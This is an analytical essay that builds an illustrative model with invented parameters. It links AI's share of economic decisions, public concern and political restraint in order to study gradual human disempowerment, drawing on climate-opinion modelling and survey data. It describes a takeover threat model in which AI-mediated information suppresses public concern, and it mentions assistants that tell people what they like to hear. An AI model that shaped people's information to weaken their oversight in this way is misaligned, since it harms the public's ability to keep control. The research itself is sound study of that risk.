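Three state variables are enough to link an economy, public opinion and politics roughly as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The model below is an illustration with invented parameters, so its dates and percentages are not forecasts. It shows what such a coupling must contain and lets readers try climate modellers' methods on a different problem.

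### Three equations

*A* is the share of economic decisions that AI makes. *C* is the share of people who favour keeping humans in control. *P* is the strength of political restraint on AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (the government blocks every new transfer of decisions to AI). One could in principle measure *A* and *C*, but *P* is only a score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a similar scale and calls it "an orientation, not a calibrated scale", and *P* should be read the same way.

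Culture: d*C*/d*t* = κ*C*(1 − *C*)[(*s* − *m*)*A* − β + δ(2*C* − 1)]

Politics: d*P*/d*t* = ρ(1 − *A*)(*C* − *P*)

Economy: d*A*/d*t* = *gA*(1 − *A*)(1 − *P*) − *rPA*

The culture equation is Bury and colleagues' replicator equation with temperature replaced by AI's share of decisions. People compare views and tend to adopt the one with the higher payoff. Visible harm from AI, such as layoffs or bad automated decisions, makes human control more attractive. Information that reaches people through AI systems can make the same harm look smaller, or make AI look indispensable.

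In the politics equation, restraint moves towards the level the public wants. The factor (1 − *A*) slows this movement as AI takes over more decisions. It represents the claim that governments listen less to people they no longer need.

The first part of the economy equation makes AI spread like most technologies, slowly while few firms use it, then fast, then slowly again when few decisions are left to take over. Restraint slows the spread. The last part lets governments return decisions to people.

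| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| κ | How fast people copy each other's views | 1 per year |
| *s* | How strongly visible harm raises concern | 1 |
| *m* | How strongly AI-mediated information lowers it | 0, 0.3 or 0.6 |
| β | Cost of favouring human control, such as dearer services | 0.2 |
| δ | Pressure to agree with the majority | 0.3 |
| ρ | Speed of politics when AI makes no decisions | 0.2 per year |
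| *g* | Speed at which AI spreads without restraint | 0.2 per year |
| *r* | Speed at which full restraint returns decisions to people | 0.1 per year |

### Concern starts late and politics slows down

When *C* is close to zero, the majority term is −δ, so concern grows only if (*s* − *m*)*A* is greater than β + δ. With the invented values, the condition is

*A* > 0.5 / (1 − *m*)

If AI-mediated information has no effect (*m* = 0), rare concern starts to spread once AI makes half of all decisions. At *m* = 0.3, the threshold rises to 71 per cent of decisions. At *m* = 0.6, it is 1.25, which *A* can never reach, so a small concerned minority stays small. The cutoff between delayed spread and no spread is *m* = 0.5, where the information hides only half of the harm.

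Meanwhile, politics responds more slowly as AI makes more decisions. Restraint takes 1/[ρ(1 − *A*)] years to close most of its gap with public opinion, which is 5 years when AI makes no decisions, 10 when it makes half and 50 when it makes 90 per cent.

The two effects are worse together than either is alone. In a numerical solution with *m* = 0, AI starts with 10 per cent of decisions, and concern and restraint both start at 5 per cent. Concern falls below 0.5 per cent by year 12, because AI's share is under the threshold for most of that time. It then recovers and passes 50 per cent in year 28. By then AI makes 95 per cent of decisions, restraint is under 3 per cent and the political response time is over a century. AI's share peaks at 97 per cent around year 34, stays above 90 per cent until year 52 and falls below 50 per cent only around year 76.

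For decades, nearly everybody in this society wants human control but hardly anybody has it. They regain it because people still make 3 per cent of decisions, so politics can still respond a little to public demand. Each restraint on AI returns some decisions to people, which makes politics respond faster. If *r* is zero, AI's share can never fall, whatever the public wants.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, the loss in the run with *m* = 0 is very long but not permanent. Permanent loss requires *m* above 0.5, and even with *m* = 0.6, a public that started out four to one in favour of human control would avoid it.

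### Control runs and one-way coupling

Bury and colleagues ran their climate model with behaviour held fixed before they let people learn. The equivalent control run here holds concern at 5 per cent throughout. A second run uses one-way coupling, in which AI's share affects opinion and politics but restraint has no effect on the economy.

| Run | AI's share in year 30 | Year 60 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
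| Concern fixed at 5% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| One-way coupling, *m* = 0 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Two-way coupling, *m* = 0 | 96% | 82% | 6% |
| Two-way coupling, *m* = 0.3 | 97% | 99% | 84% |
| Two-way coupling, *m* = 0.6 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

For about the first 37 years, AI has a larger share in the coupled run, where opinion responds, than in the control run, where opinion is fixed. This is because concern fades while AI is still rare, and the little restraint there was fades with it. A modeller who stopped at year 30 would therefore conclude that public opinion speeds up disempowerment, although by year 100 it appears to prevent it.

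With one-way coupling, concern passes half at nearly the same time as in the two-way run, but restraint stalls at about 5 per cent because AI takes over the remaining decisions before politics can respond. The later recovery in the two-way run therefore comes from restraint acting on the economy, not from a difference in concern about AI.

A real project could take *A* from an existing economic model instead of a single equation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model of AI automation, much as DICE is one of climate change. In GATE, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An opinion module could read the automated share of tasks from GATE each year.

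Feeding restraint back into GATE would be harder, because an imaginary planner chooses all the investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the standard version the planner foresees the future perfectly, so it would know from the start about a backlash in year 28 and would invest differently in year 1. GATE also leaves out rules that keep certain jobs for people, the most obvious form *P* could take. One-way coupling is feasible now, but two-way coupling would need a different kind of economic model, such as the agent-based ones that climate economists have linked to simulated voters.

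### The shape of the response and the starting point

The culture equation assumes that concern rises in proportion to AI's share. The study that joined risk perception to C-ROADS showed how much such a choice can matter, so the next table tests two alternatives. It replaces *A* in the concern term with its square root, for a public that reacts early, or with its cube, for one that reacts late. The table gives AI's share of decisions when rare concern starts to spread and, in brackets, the political response time at that point.

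| Public response | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Early (square root) | 25% (7 years) | 51% (10 years) |
| Proportional | 50% (10 years) | 71% (18 years) |
| Late (cube) | 79% (24 years) | 89% (47 years) |

The three curves coincide when AI makes no decisions and when it makes all of them, and differ only in between. Even so, switching from the early curve to the late one delays concern more than raising *m* from 0 to 0.3 does.

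People may also react to where they think AI is heading. In Bury and colleagues' model, people extrapolate the recent temperature trend. If the public projected AI's share of decisions ten years ahead in the same way, it would begin to worry when that share was about 20 per cent instead of 50. In the example, the worry then begins around year 4 instead of year 12, but politics still takes a little over six years to respond.

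Starting opinion matters as much. If half of the public favours human control at the outset and *m* = 0, concern dips to 30 per cent and recovers by year 20. Restraint builds up in the meantime, and AI's share peaks at about 51 per cent instead of 97. With *m* = 0.6, concern drops below half within a year and then falls to almost nothing. A modeller could get a reassuring or an alarming result through the choice of starting values alone, so these values need to be measured.

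### What a hindcast could use

The best candidate for measuring *A* is a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, when the Bureau first asked about AI, 3.7 per cent of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the share was about 10 per cent. If that share follows the S-shaped curve in the economy equation, its growth rate was about 0.5 a year, two and a half times the invented value of *g*.

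The series then breaks in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. The share jumped to about 18 per cent, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17 and 20 per cent up to May 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share among firms with at least 250 employees had reached about 41 per cent by October. The wording changed again on 19 October, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The longest period with one wording is just over two years.

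A bigger problem is that the survey counts firms that use AI, not decisions that AI makes. Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57 per cent of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok reports that only a tenth of firms using AI, or roughly 2 per cent of all firms, say it has performed a task that an employee used to do. At the other extreme, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' survey of executives, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), finds that 69 per cent of firms use AI. Some of the gap comes from how the surveys ask about AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that a single general question can miss users whom a list of specific technologies would catch.

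These figures give the model very different starting points. With *g* = 0.2 and no restraint, AI would take almost 20 years to go from making 2 per cent of decisions to making half, but under 8 years if it started at 18 per cent. If it started at 69 per cent, it would already be past half. The lowest figure is probably closest to what *A* means, though even a firm that has handed over a task may keep the decisions about it.

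For *C*, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same basic question every year since 2021. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that the 2021 question used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined it first. Roser compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but the shares depended on the wording, and many people chose a middle answer when one was offered. Concern about AI is also different from wanting people in charge. Pasquini (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter in *Americans Are Open to AI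 in Healthcare*, which reports that Americans accept AI for many medical tasks but mostly want a human to review its work. Asking that question every year, and extending it to banks, employers and courts, would give a much better series for *C*.

Even this short record contradicts the model. With 38 per cent of people concerned and AI making about 4 per cent of decisions, the culture equation predicts that concern will fall by over 5 percentage points in a year, but it rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A slower κ would shrink the predicted fall but could not turn it into a rise. The most likely explanation is that people reacted to what they saw and read about AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, long before AI made many decisions. That is a reason to put expected rather than present AI into the concern term, as in the version with foresight. Concern then stayed flat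 for three years while the share of firms using AI more than doubled, which a simple version with foresight would not predict either.

No existing data series measures *P*. A modeller could score the AI laws in force each year by how restrictive they are, or use the indicators that Sahoo proposes in *Policy Myopia*, such as how often people challenge an AI recommendation and how long experts stay in their posts. Sahoo would ideally want more than 30 years of data from several institutions. Moore and colleagues had eight years of polls and carbon prices from nine countries but could not tell some of their parameters apart. The AI data cover only two of the three variables, and those two series overlap for about three years in one country.

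A model of *A* should at least beat firms' own forecasts, a modest test that is already possible. The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that 9 per cent planned to at the start of 2025, which matched the share using it by the end of June.

### Parameters without data

Only one of the eight parameters, *g*, has a directly relevant data series, and that series covers firms. The other seven are guesses, and some would remain guesses even with a long data record.

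| Parameter | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Yearly surveys of concern | Surveys that follow the same people and record who changed their minds |
| *s* | Polls about AI and jobs | Concern before and after AI affects a workplace |
| *m* | Persuasion experiments lasting minutes or weeks | The effect of years of AI-written news and advice about AI |
| β | Stated wish for human review | What people would give up to keep it |
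| δ | Studies of climate norms | The same for AI |
| ρ | Links between opinion and laws in other fields | How fast AI laws follow opinion |
| *r* | Scattered cases of firms or agencies dropping AI | A count of decisions returned to people |

The equation contains *s* and *m* only as the difference *s* − *m*. A public that sees a lot of harm and hears a lot of reassurance therefore behaves the same as one that sees little harm and hears no reassurance, and data on *A* and *C* cannot distinguish the two. An experiment could distinguish them by changing what people learn through AI without changing their exposure to its effects. The distinction matters for policy because better information would help only the first public.

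The factor (1 − *A*) is a guess about the form of an equation rather than the value of a parameter. A cautious modeller might instead leave it out, or cube it so that politics slows down much earlier. If AI makes 2 per cent of decisions, the speed of politics is 98 per cent of its normal level with the original factor, 94 per cent with the cube and 100 per cent with no factor, differences too small to detect in a record of laws. At 90 per cent, the response times are 50 years, 5,000 years and 5 years respectively. The data that could distinguish the three versions will therefore arrive only when it is late to use them.

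### The signs of the loops

The model shares some balancing and reinforcing loops with the climate models and adds a reinforcing loop of its own.

| Loop | Climate models | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm raises concern, concern brings restraint, restraint reduces harm | Balancing | Balancing if *s* > *m*, reinforcing if *m* > *s* |
| People follow the majority | Reinforcing | Reinforcing |
| A technology spreads more easily once it is common | Reinforcing, and lowers emissions | Reinforcing, and raises AI's share |
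| Harm slows the political response, so harm grows | Usually left out | Reinforcing |

In the third row, learning by doing helps AI, whereas in the model by Moore and colleagues it makes solar panels cheaper and so helps the side that wants change. The last row contains the main claim about disempowerment. Its nearest climate counterpart is the loop that Livermore raised, in which climate damage weakens governments.

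The signs of the feedback loops don't determine the outcome on their own. With *m* = 0.6, the first loop is still balancing, because more AI raises concern, but the effect is too weak to get a minority started.

Researchers also disagree about the signs of the feedbacks. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo links culture, politics and the economy through reinforcing feedbacks only. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) uses copying rules much like the replicator equation to model agencies that review grant proposals with AI. In this model, heavy use of AI that people don't regard as legitimate leads to public rejection and lawsuits. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) mentions another negative feedback: automation increases inequality, which causes political instability that limits further automation. In *On the Joint Evolution of Culture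 and Political Institutions*, Bisin and Verdier (2024) work out conditions under which culture and institutions strengthen or weaken each other's changes. Their approach is the most useful of these for a modeller because it derives the sign instead of assuming it.

It is also worth checking that a loop in a diagram exists in the equations. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop from human cognition to data quality, to AI capability, and back to cognition. The equation for cognition includes neither data quality nor AI capability, only how much people rely on AI, which is set outside the model, so the loop never closes. The paper also reports a critical level of reliance at which the system tips into decline. But for any fixed reliance above zero, the printed equations are linear and have one stable equilibrium, so more reliance makes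 things worse gradually. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual, not as a validated description of society. Letting reliance grow as AI improves would be a simple way to close the loop.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

Every climate model in the earlier sections has a physical core. Carbon dioxide traps heat according to laws that physicists have tested for over a century, and the simple carbon cycle that Bury and colleagues use had reproduced past temperatures before anyone coupled it to a model of public opinion. If their opinion equation is wrong, the climate half of the model still works. The disempowerment model has no comparably tested core. Without opinion and politics, it reduces to a curve for the spread of AI with one unmeasured parameter. GATE offers a more detailed core, but Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of its key values.

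The core also gives climate modellers a fixed scale, since a degree means the same in 1900 and 2100, and in every country. The meaning of a "decision" is not fixed in this way. An AI system that approves a million card payments makes more decisions than a board that closes a factory, but weighting decisions by money or importance would change *A* enormously.

AI increasingly writes, selects and summarises what people read, including what they read about AI. Warming doesn't alter the channels through which people learn about it. Companies have paid to spread doubt about climate science, but that doubt isn't a physical effect of warming. The term *m* therefore has no counterpart in the physics of climate change. It also affects the evidence that modellers would use. People who answer a survey about AI may have formed their views with its help, so measured concern can fall either because harm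 fell or because *m* rose.

The AI case is in some ways more favourable than the climate case. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after emissions stop, whereas a company can in principle take a decision back from an AI system immediately. Taking it back becomes much harder once the people who used to make that decision have left or forgotten how. The model represents all of this with the constant *r*, which is surely too simple, because *r* should fall the longer AI has been making the decision.

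### Balancing forces the model may underrate

*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the model, this means removing the factor (1 − *A*), so that politics always responds in 5 years. With *m* = 0, AI's share then peaks at 93 per cent instead of 97 and falls below half around year 40 instead of year 76. Elections that keep working therefore bring AI's share down sooner, but they don't prevent the peak, because concern still comes late.

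A weaker version of the argument concerns who owns the machines. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. If widespread ownership of AI preserved half of the political influence that people would otherwise lose, the factor would be 1 − *A*/2, and the response time at *A* = 0.9 would be 9 years instead of 50. Norway is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

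Markets could stop AI's spread at some share *K* below 1, which turns (1 − *A*) in the economy equation into (*K* − *A*). Some customers may insist on human doctors or teachers, and *The Human Utility Factor* describes a harsher limit, in which automation cuts wages so far that demand collapses. With *K* = 0.6, the political response time never exceeds 12.5 years. But if *m* = 0.3, a small minority's concern spreads only once AI's share exceeds 71 per cent, so AI would settle near 60 per cent and nobody would act to reduce it. Bury and colleagues found a similar effect when they dimmed the sun in their model and people lost their reason to cut emissions.

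Treating *g* as constant is also questionable. Jedlička objects that gradual accounts of disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress, and a fixed *g* builds in that assumption. A chip shortage or a run of expensive failures would temporarily lower *g*, and lawsuits like those in the science-funding model would raise *r*.

Rival AI systems would mainly affect *m*. If competing assistants exposed each other's errors and omissions, they could lower *m* from 0.6 to 0.3. In the example, that turns a loss without recovery into one that ends after almost 120 years. Competition could also worsen disempowerment by pushing firms to adopt AI faster, which would raise *g*, or by rewarding whichever assistant tells people what they like to hear.

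One of these forces can't simply replace another. If *m* = 0.6 and 5 per cent of people are concerned at the start, even perfectly responsive elections achieve nothing, because politicians follow a public that has stopped objecting. A well-informed public with *m* = 0 still waits decades if politics has become extremely slow.
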